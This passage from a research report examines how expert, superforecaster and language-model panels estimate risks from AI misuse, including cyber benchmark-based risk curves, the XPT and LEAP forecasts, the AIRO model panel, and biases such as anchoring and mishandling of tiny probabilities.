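Disagreement about quantities matters so much in this formula because they have no upper limit, while the chances of success can't exceed 100%. Without AI, the supplied chances of success at the five technical stages were 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to about 11%. Even if AI made success certain at all five stages, that would raise the number of successful attacks only about ninefold. Tripling both the number of groups and the number of attempts each makes would have the same effect, and an expert could expect larger increases than that.

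The human panel's distribution of losses was very lopsided, with a mean above the 75th percentile. A minority of draws with very large losses therefore accounts for much of the expected loss, and these draws may come mainly from one or two experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### Where current models fall on the curves

To get a risk estimate from the curve, the researchers must convert a model's overall score into the hardest task it can solve. In October 2025 they did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of a 37-task subset of Cybench, or about 20 tasks. They assumed that these were the 20 easiest of the 42 tasks in the benchmark's files, so the hardest was a task with a solve time of 45 minutes. The human panel hadn't considered that task, so the researchers used the nearest easier one it had considered, which had a solve time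 of 11 minutes. Because the curve has only five points, rounding down can substantially understate a model's ability.

The conversion for BountyBench was rougher. The best agent with published results had detected five flaws, which the researchers had ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty. They added these ranks to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. The real agent had solved three much harder tasks and missed most of the easy ones, so it didn't resemble the model that the experts had been told to imagine.

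The researchers also seem to have made a mistake when they moved from position 14 to a task the human panel had considered. The task they chose is at position 13 in their text but at position 16 in their table. If the table is right, they should have followed their rule down to the task at position 3, the easiest the panel considered.

Models have since reached the top of Cybench. *Section 3* of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview summarizes the cyber results and gives the following scores on 35 of the tasks.

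| Model | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result differently, as success within 30 attempts. That would be a weaker result, since the experts' condition requires a model to succeed nearly every time. But in both accounts Mythos Preview solved every task at the first attempt, and Anthropic published those results in April 2026. The last point on each Cybench curve therefore applies now. In the pilot, that point is the estimate of 40 to 65%, or 38% according to Group B and 72% according to Group A. On the later panel's curve, the best models moved from the second of the five points to the fifth in about six months.

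Models have continued to improve since April, but the leading ones are all at the end of the Cybench curve, which would give the same probability for each of them. According to AI World, Anthropic had already written in its system card for Opus 4.6 that Cybench was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". SaferAI's researchers would have to choose another benchmark today under their selection rules.

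The current best score on BountyBench is less clear. The best detection rate that Murray and colleagues could find was 12.5%, from an OpenAI coding agent using the o3 model, and they suspected that it understated what newer models could do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database lists ten agents, the same number as the original study, so it probably contains no models from 2026. The best detection rate is almost certainly much higher by now. The detection tasks measure the ability to find unknown flaws in real code, and AI World reports that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in real software without human help, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

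Without a current BountyBench score, nobody can use the panel's curves to calculate today's total risk from ransomware. The estimates for breaking into the company's systems, the number of groups and the number of attempts all depend on that benchmark, and the last two have no ceiling.

The newer evidence weakens part of Group B's argument. Group B doubted that success at isolated puzzles would carry over to real systems, but a model has now found old flaws in widely used software. The group's point about criminals' ability to use such a model still holds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a similar public dispute, in which sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggeration and note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber tests.

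A new panel would have better benchmarks to choose from. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting real flaws in browser software, on a 16-step scale. Organisers could ask experts about several of those steps, and wouldn't need a language model to rank the tasks by difficulty.

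### Whether attack data from 2026 can test the estimates

The pilot's estimate is a success rate. Checking it would require knowing how many criminal groups got past the phishing stage at large companies and then failed. Attackers don't publish their failures, and many companies never detect them. Victims also hide some successful attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues found that information on success at each stage, broken down by type of attacker and defender, is rare even for attacks without AI.

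Counts of successful attacks are easier to find, but they would be a weak test of the later study because its baseline is very uncertain. The researchers' best guess was that ten groups made attacks of this kind, with 200 attempts each per year. At an 11% success rate, ignoring the stages that nearly always succeed, this gives about 220 successful attacks per year. But they estimated that there could be anywhere from 1 to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts. The two low values give about 8 successful attacks, and the two high values give about 2,200. If investigators counted 1,000 successful attacks in 2026, AI might have increased the number more than fourfold, or the baseline estimate might have been too low.

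Comparing damage from year to year, as Murray and colleagues propose in their methodology paper, would avoid some of this uncertainty. But attack numbers change for other reasons too. Police disrupted LockBit's operations in February 2024, and some groups have stopped encrypting files and now only steal them, which would take them out of this scenario. The estimates also assume that every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders don't improve their own tools in response. Neither was true in 2026. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders.

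Private records from companies that investigate break-ins would allow a more direct test, because they can show how far each attacker got, including some who failed before encrypting anything. Murray and colleagues suggest that future studies use such records, as an earlier study did with incident records from Google's threat-intelligence teams. If more intruders were reaching the later stages at companies with similar defences, that would be evidence about the success rates the experts estimated.

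## Choosing who answers: domain experts, superforecasters or language models

Domain experts know how hard the tested tasks are and what else an attacker would need, while superforecasters have more practice in putting numbers on uncertain events. Some researchers now use language models as panellists too, because they cost far less than people and can answer thousands of questions.

The choice of who answers sometimes makes a large difference to the estimate. In a 2022 tournament, biorisk experts gave a probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen that was a hundred times as high as the superforecasters' figure. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk survey, the two groups gave similar answers.

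### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they shared their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Williams reports the biology forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biorisk, including eight graduate students and one professor. The organisers recruited experts through advertisements and by approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They feared that people writing down their reasons in team discussions would generate dangerous ideas, so they asked the gravest questions about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament. All 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only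 seven completed the second, along with 73 superforecasters.

The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The figures for deaths of more than 1% of humanity come from the last stage of the tournament, and the others come from the second survey. The deaths must occur within a five-year period, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
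|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

The hundredfold gap between the groups' extinction estimates comes mostly from disagreement about what happens after a catastrophe has begun. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the experts thought one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction, and the superforecasters one in 80. The groups differed by a factor of less than four on whether the catastrophe would happen at all. Most questions about AI misuse concern outbreaks that kill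 10,000 or 100,000 people, so the extinction figures are a poor guide to how much the groups would disagree on those questions.

The expert medians are also unstable. Each is the middle of only seven answers, so one more respondent could have moved it a long way.

The gap shrank or reversed on smaller and more specific events. The experts expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 2. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others, while the experts' medians were zero for both. The superforecasters also expected more laboratory escapes that kill over 1,000 people (0.68, against the experts' 0.5).

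The same experts expected no attack on that scale by 2050 but gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100, which is hard to reconcile. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes. The experts may also have had in mind a route that the questions missed, such as a release by an AI system. The later deadline and accidents with engineered pathogens could also explain some of the difference. A person who sees a 5% chance of one attack may also write "0" when asked how many attacks to expect. Organisers can catch such a mismatch only if they ask the same people both the direct question and the questions about stages.

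### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions about AI every few weeks or months. Its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported few differences between experts and superforecasters. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, held in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

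Superforecasters don't always give the lower estimate. Fifty deaths is a low threshold, and respondents most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyber attacks to cross it. They named deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. A forecaster who starts from how often large accidents happen may well give a high probability on this question and a very low one for extinction.

LEAP also asked for estimates under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The next table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The estimates without a scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

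| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario | Rapid ÷ slow | Rapid ÷ no scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 5 | 2 |

The institute's headline figure, a roughly fivefold increase, compares the rapid world with the slow one. The risk multiplier is 2 to 3.3 because it compares the rapid world with what the experts expect anyway. Both figures are correct, but the fivefold increase is not comparable to the fivefold rise in the 2025 biorisk survey.

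*Introducing LEAP* put the average expert's probability of the rapid scenario at 23%. If that still held in 2026, the multiplier could not exceed 1 divided by 0.23, or about 4.3, so 3.3 is close to the ceiling. About three-quarters of the risk by 2030 would then come from the rapid scenario (0.23 × 1% out of 0.3%). The calculation is rough because it mixes a mean with medians and an older survey with a newer one, and one reader disputed the institute's summary of the 23% answer. But it suggests that the experts' risk estimates for the next few years depend heavily on how likely they think rapid progress is.

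The multipliers for cybercrime are much smaller. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, a ratio of about 1.5. Criminals already stole nearly $21 billion in 2025, so AI has less room to multiply the total than it does with an event that has never happened. The ratio was already 1.24 for 2026 ($31 billion against $25 billion), although the scenarios describe AI progress by 2030. Respondents apparently treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already improving fast in 2026.

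### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

One explanation is selection. People who worry about engineered pandemics are more likely to study them, and advertising among people concerned with existential risk attracts more of the worried ones. The tournament's organisers agreed when a reader raised this. They had recruited partly through the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and thought their biorisk experts were probably more concerned than attendees of an ordinary conference on global health security.

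The figures for AI support the same conclusion. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on this scale by 2100. Four years later, LEAP's experts gave 5%, although AI had become far more capable. The questions weren't identical, but the most likely reason for the fall seems to be that the two projects asked different people.

General worry among the experts doesn't fit all the tournament results, though. It should also have raised their estimates of laboratory escapes and very large attacks, but these were lower than the superforecasters'. A narrower selection, for people who take extinction in particular seriously, would fit the results better.

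Williams notes that superforecasters' record rests largely on short-run questions, and that nobody knows whether their accuracy carries over to the end of the century. On questions that resolve within months, "nothing dramatic will happen" is often right. Tournaments may therefore select for people who are slow to expect a break with the past, which is usually a virtue but would be a serious fault if AI caused such a break.

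Differences over base rates are another possible explanation. A base rate is the frequency of similar events in the past, and it depends on which events one counts. For pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, the tournament's teams most often used a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would give a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then estimated a much lower chance, citing vaccines, antibiotics and better hygiene. For attacks with biological weapons, most counted only confirmed attacks of the size specified in the question, which usually gave a base rate of zero. Others wanted to include failed or suspected attempts.

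Panellists who start from zero have to justify any increase in their estimate, while those who start from the number of groups that have tried have to explain why such groups will keep failing. We can't tell from the historical evidence which starting point is better. That is a reason to show every panellist the same list of past incidents, including the failures, and ask which ones they counted.

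Experts and superforecasters may also disagree about how fast AI will progress. If that were their only disagreement, their conditional estimates would match and only their baselines would differ. Take two hypothetical forecasters who both put the annual risk of an attack at 1.5% if a model passes a certain test and 0.3% if none does. One thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will pass, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance. Their baselines are then 0.42% and 1.02%, and their risk multipliers are 3.6 and 1.5. The forecaster who expects faster progress has the higher baseline and the lower multiplier, even though both agree on what a pass would mean. Organisers can distinguish this disagreement from one about danger by also asking how likely a pass is.

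Estimates sometimes differ because people mean different things by "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Even assuming society takes pragmatic steps to reduce these risks, the experts gave weapons and cyber attacks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and no risk got less than 5%. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 71% likely. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. The two groups of experts probably don't disagree that much about the world, and LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity must be far higher than what most people in the Delphi study had in mind.

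### Bringing the two sides together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of such a disagreement by having 11 people worried about AI debate 11 sceptics. This was the project that produced the condition about METR's finding. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the debate. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them.

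Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31 hours. Participants read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

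The organisers found little sign that people had failed to engage or to understand each other. Each group could summarise the other's case well, although one reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary omitted the worried group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the groups could find that would be answered by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

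They even agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among worried participants. The two groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried participants.

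The remaining disagreement seemed to be a difference in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader suggested a less psychological reason for that trust, which is that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory because the historical record is evidence against the prediction.

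The project concerned extinction from AI and included no biological attacks, so its figures can't be used to estimate biorisk. But as in the tournament, people roughly agreed about an early step and disagreed enormously about how far things would go from there. If 80 hours of work barely changed anyone's views, a two-hour workshop is unlikely to produce agreement between people with such different outlooks. An organiser who has both groups on a panel should publish their answers separately, since a single median would depend mainly on how many people from each group accepted the invitation.

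### The Lugar survey and the experts' record

Weapons experts have made similar forecasts before. In 2005, the office of US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of about 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. On average, they gave about a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and about a 33% chance of a major biological attack. Neither had happened by 2015.

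This is modest evidence against the experts. Assuming the two attacks were independent, the chance of seeing neither would have been 48% if their true probabilities were 29% and 33%, and 94% if each were 3%. A decade without either attack is therefore about twice as likely on the lower estimates as on the higher ones. Someone who initially thought the two sets of estimates equally plausible should now give the lower set a probability of about two in three. It would take several such surveys to show that specialists in this field routinely exaggerate.

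The survey had the same selection problem as the tournament, because its forecasters were people who spend their careers preventing such attacks. It also included no superforecasters for comparison. Comparing the two groups directly requires questions that resolve soon. In the most relevant comparison so far, Parry and colleagues checked both groups' forecasts against the result of a laboratory trial.

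### Language models in place of experts

For the eight cyber scenarios without a human panel, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different skills, one per copy. Each copy had to break the benchmark task into steps, judge how hard they were, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and give a final answer. The researchers used a single round because a second had made little difference in early tests. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

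To test this method, the researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware attack that nine people had assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model of the attack multiplies the factors. If two quantities are each 70% lower, the expected loss is 91% lower. In places, the humans expected AI to increase the total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did.

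The simulated experts could still be right, because the human average depended heavily on a few very large estimates and nobody has counted the attacks. But the eight other scenarios had no human panel for comparison, and Murray and colleagues think the estimates of total risk there may be systematically too low.

The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk when the AI in the question could solve a harder task as well as the easier ones, as did two of the five people in the Cybench pilot. The model simulating the experts may have based its estimates on each task's relevance to the attack and ignored the rest of the condition, or its estimates may have reflected mistakes in the researchers' ranking of the tasks. The nine human experts mostly avoided the problem, but they saw all the tasks at once, which could have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates.

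A related fault lowered the results in two scenarios, espionage by a top-level state group and ransomware against a large company. In both, the estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 was lower than the risk with no AI. The simulated experts reasoned that imperfect tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. A narrower range can reduce the estimated risk by itself. Suppose the baseline for the number of groups has a best guess of 10, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 40. The researchers' formula for quantities weights the best guess four times and each end once, so the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, or 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but gives a range of 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10. The estimated risk then drops by about a quarter, even though the best guess for the number of groups is unchanged.

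### Testing a panel of models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly, using Delphi studies in which language models played both the experts and the mediator. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three or four months, and its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study, so *Scalable Delphi* isn't fully independent of it.

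They first checked the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. On three benchmarks, the panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. But the panels' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

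When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels could no longer predict scores on two of the benchmarks, and the correlation between their predictions and the actual scores became slightly negative. The panels regained most of this ability when the researchers restored the agents' names, so they were evidently relying on prior knowledge of which AI systems are better. This knowledge helps predict scores, but the hard part of estimating misuse risk is getting from the score to the harm. That step requires other information, such as how many ransomware groups there are, which a model could lack even if it predicted every Cybench result perfectly.

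For the harder part, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare the simulated panels with human ones. They repeated both SaferAI studies and an older study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities. They differed most on open-ended counts and distant dates, where people were also least certain.

In the ransomware study, the researchers traced one persistent gap to an ambiguity in the question. They reworded it after reading the models' reasons, and the new estimates were consistent. The original organisers would have had to call back nine busy people to do this. Testing draft questions may be the best current use of simulated experts. If five copies of a model interpret a question in two different ways, some human experts probably will too, and checking before inviting them takes little effort.

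Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people, because models trained on much of the same text can easily share a mistake, and asking more of them won't reveal it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. The simulated experts in the SaferAI study also varied less than the human experts, despite being given five different personas.

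The models' answers also agreed on the cause. At default settings, 88% of them gave loss of control over AI as the main reason for existential risk, and almost none gave malicious use. That may be reasonable for extinction, but an organiser who wants to know about terrorists and asks a model about "AI risk" in general is likely to get an answer about a different risk.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

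In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a weekly set of risk forecasts made entirely by language models. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO uses the four best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family, and takes the median of their forecasts. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. All four come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which limits the panel's variety.

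The table compares AIRO's first published forecasts with estimates LEAP's experts made a few months earlier. The questions were similar but not identical. A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

| Catastrophe | LEAP experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
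| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Here the models' estimates are higher than people's, whereas those of SaferAI's simulated experts were lower, so we can't correct for a general tendency of models to estimate high or low. The difference in the table comes mostly from the estimates of AI risk. Subtracting the AI risk from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5% for AIRO and 2.2% for the experts, though subtracting medians is only a rough guide.

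The four models didn't agree either. Their forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The two middle forecasts average 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, with Opus 5 far below them. If a new release replaced one of the four on the panel, the median could move even if nothing else had changed. People following the weekly figure need to check whether the same models are still answering, which they can do from the individual forecasts the institute publishes.

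AIRO tracks biorisk through the cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics. A threshold can be met through deaths or through an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, with $220 billion counting the same as 100,000 deaths. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people and shut down a large economy could therefore count. The 0.3% and 1.5% in the institute's 2025 survey referred only to an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so AIRO's biorisk forecasts are not updates of those figures.

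The conditional questions in AIRO are about general AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then estimates the risks assuming the score turns out higher or lower than its forecast. In September, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. Across the four models, the estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast.

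That factor can't be compared with LEAP's 3.3 for rapid progress, because a slightly better index score in six months would be much less surprising than AI that outperforms everyone by 2030. The institute could easily add narrower conditions, and AIRO would suit a question like "what if a model on sale to the public reaches this score on this test?", which a human panel could never answer every week.

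### How accurate models are on conditional questions

The case for AIRO rests on how well language models have answered ordinary forecasting questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Models seem to be worse at conditional questions.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports from conversations at the institute that it had tested language models on conditional questions about a year earlier. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought current models were still behind the best superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether the models were better or worse than an average intelligent person. The institute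 is working on a benchmark that should give a clearer answer within months.

This is second-hand and the test is old for this field, so the problem may already be smaller. But it fits the SaferAI study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost track of a condition in its instructions. Until the new benchmark is ready, parity on ForecastBench is a reason to take AIRO's 0.47% seriously, but it gives much less support to the factor of 1.42.

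Causal questions are harder still. Alexander suggests splitting a forecast into many combinations of circumstances and changing only one circumstance. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a model. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The institute plans to test models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

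Both people and models have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it had done so by September. A conditional question partly avoids this error, because the respondent doesn't have to predict when a model will pass the test. But the baseline still depends on that prediction, so a forecaster who habitually expects progress too late will tend to make the risk multiplier too large.

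An organiser recruiting a panel now could divide the questions by stage of attack. A virologist is the right person to ask whether a beginner could complete a laboratory procedure. Superforecasters are better suited to estimating how many people will attempt an attack in a given year, because this is closer to the questions they practise on and laboratory knowledge helps little with it. Both groups can also estimate the overall risk, which shows whether they disagree about anything beyond their own stages. The organiser can use language models to test the wording of the questions beforehand, and to answer them again when a new test result arrives and the human panel is no longer available.

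## Checking the answers for bias and combining them

When a panel has finished, the organisers have each person's baseline estimate, conditional estimate and, if they asked for it, estimated probability of the evaluation result. Some of these estimates reflect how the organisers asked the questions rather than what the panellists believe. Most evidence about such errors comes from psychology, medicine and geopolitical forecasting, because AI panels have usually been too small for experiments.

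| Error | How it shows in the answers | Seen in AI studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a supplied number | Answers cluster near the number | Probably, but hard to tell from agreement |
| Rising answers to tasks in rising order | Estimates climb with each task | Yes, participants reported it |
| Answering as the question seems to expect | Almost every condition raises the risk | Not tested directly |
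| Poor discrimination among tiny probabilities | Round numbers, and answers that change with the format | Yes, in a public survey |
| Ranges that are too narrow | The truth falls outside them too often | Yes, in simulated panels |
| Convergence in discussion | The spread shrinks within each group | Yes |
| Misread questions | One answer is far from the rest | Yes |

### Supplied numbers, rising tasks and leading questions

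In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number shifted the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% as much.

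Anchors can bias even people who have the evidence in front of them. In *Heuristic Vetoing*, participants searched images for a camouflaged face. Before some images, they saw a percentage chance that the face was there. They believed a drone had calculated this number, but it was random. The researchers concluded that such a number can override the information in the image.

Panellists should give a supplied baseline some weight, because it isn't a random number, but it's hard to tell how much they gave it. In the Cybench workshop, Murray and colleagues supplied a baseline of 25%, and every final answer for the easiest task was between 25.5% and 30%. The experts may have stayed near 25% because they had just read it, or because they thought a model that could solve only an easy task would hardly help. Organisers could find out by telling a random half of a larger panel 15% and the other half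 35%, and correcting the figure afterwards. It's also unclear how much Righetti's draft influenced the reviewers who saw it before giving their own estimates.

A panellist's own first answer can also be an anchor. According to *What Do You Think?*, which used expert opinion to predict survey response rates, anchoring may lead experts to shrink the differences between groups because they start from a number they already have. Someone who has just written a baseline of 0.3% may adjust it too little when she considers the test result, making her risk multiplier too small. If half the panel answers the conditional question first, organisers can see whether the order matters. The same paper describes availability bias, in which easily recalled events distort an estimate. A panel that meets in the week of a large ransomware attack will probably expect more of them, so organisers should record the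 date of each answer.

The Cybench participants saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some told the organisers that they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. This matters because the slope of the curve was the main result. Starting half the panel with the hardest task would show how much of the slope comes from the order. But a falling or random order may produce more contradictions, such as a lower risk estimate for a more capable model.

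Leading questions are harder to detect. "If AI could do this, what would the risk be?" suggests that the risk should rise, and a respondent may feel odd answering "no change" to thirteen such questions. Organisers can test for this by including a condition that should make no difference, such as a record score at chess. If the panel's estimates of biological risk rise for that condition too, the size of the rise shows roughly how much of the other increases to distrust. The superforecasters surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues passed something like this test, since a question about language models and chess had no value to them.

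Forecasters' written explanations can also help. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) sorts these explanations into patterns, including adjusting up and adjusting down from a stated baseline. The researchers expected forecasters who adjust down to be more accurate and those who adjust up to be less accurate. That makes sense for most forecasting questions, because the dramatic event usually doesn't happen, but it would be a bad rule for AI capabilities, which have often arrived earlier than forecasters expected. For misuse risk, organisers can at least check whether an explanation names the baseline and gives a specific reason for adjusting from it.

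### Very small probabilities

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most research on how to ask for forecasts concerns questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. The baseline in the institute's biorisk survey was 0.3%, well below that range. Estimates of small probabilities are unstable, according to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, because people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking about a rare attack can therefore create some of the concern that the survey is meant to measure.

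After its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

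The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. Readers of the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that odds remind people of lotteries and percentages remind them of elections. Another suspected the examples, many of which were very unlikely events. To separate the two explanations, this reader proposed showing some people the rare examples as percentages and showing others odds with only common examples, such as the roll of a die.

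An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and on experts, most of whom already had views on the subject. That seems likely, but even a tenfold effect would turn 0.3% into 0.03%, and a government might respond differently to those two figures. The format may affect the multiplier less than the estimates, because lowering both answers tenfold leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

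An easy precaution is to ask for each small probability in both formats and send back any answers that don't match. Organisers can also show comparisons that cover the whole plausible range, so that the examples don't bias the estimates in one direction. Dividing the attack into stages helps too, because some stages then have probabilities in the familiar range. Righetti's reviewers could think about a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, although they still had to estimate how often one person in a million would attempt an attack.

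### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the truth, the ranges often contain it much less than 90% of the time. *Health Opportunity Costs* therefore asked clinicians and health policy specialists for 80% ranges, which typically show less overconfidence.

Practice and feedback seem to help. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes four tournaments that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored between 2011 and 2015, with questions on topics from pandemics to changes of leadership. In one three-year geopolitical tournament, the confidence of thousands of forecasters exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%, and the gap was largest on their most confident forecasts. Unlike geopolitical forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, a panel on biological attacks may never get that feedback.

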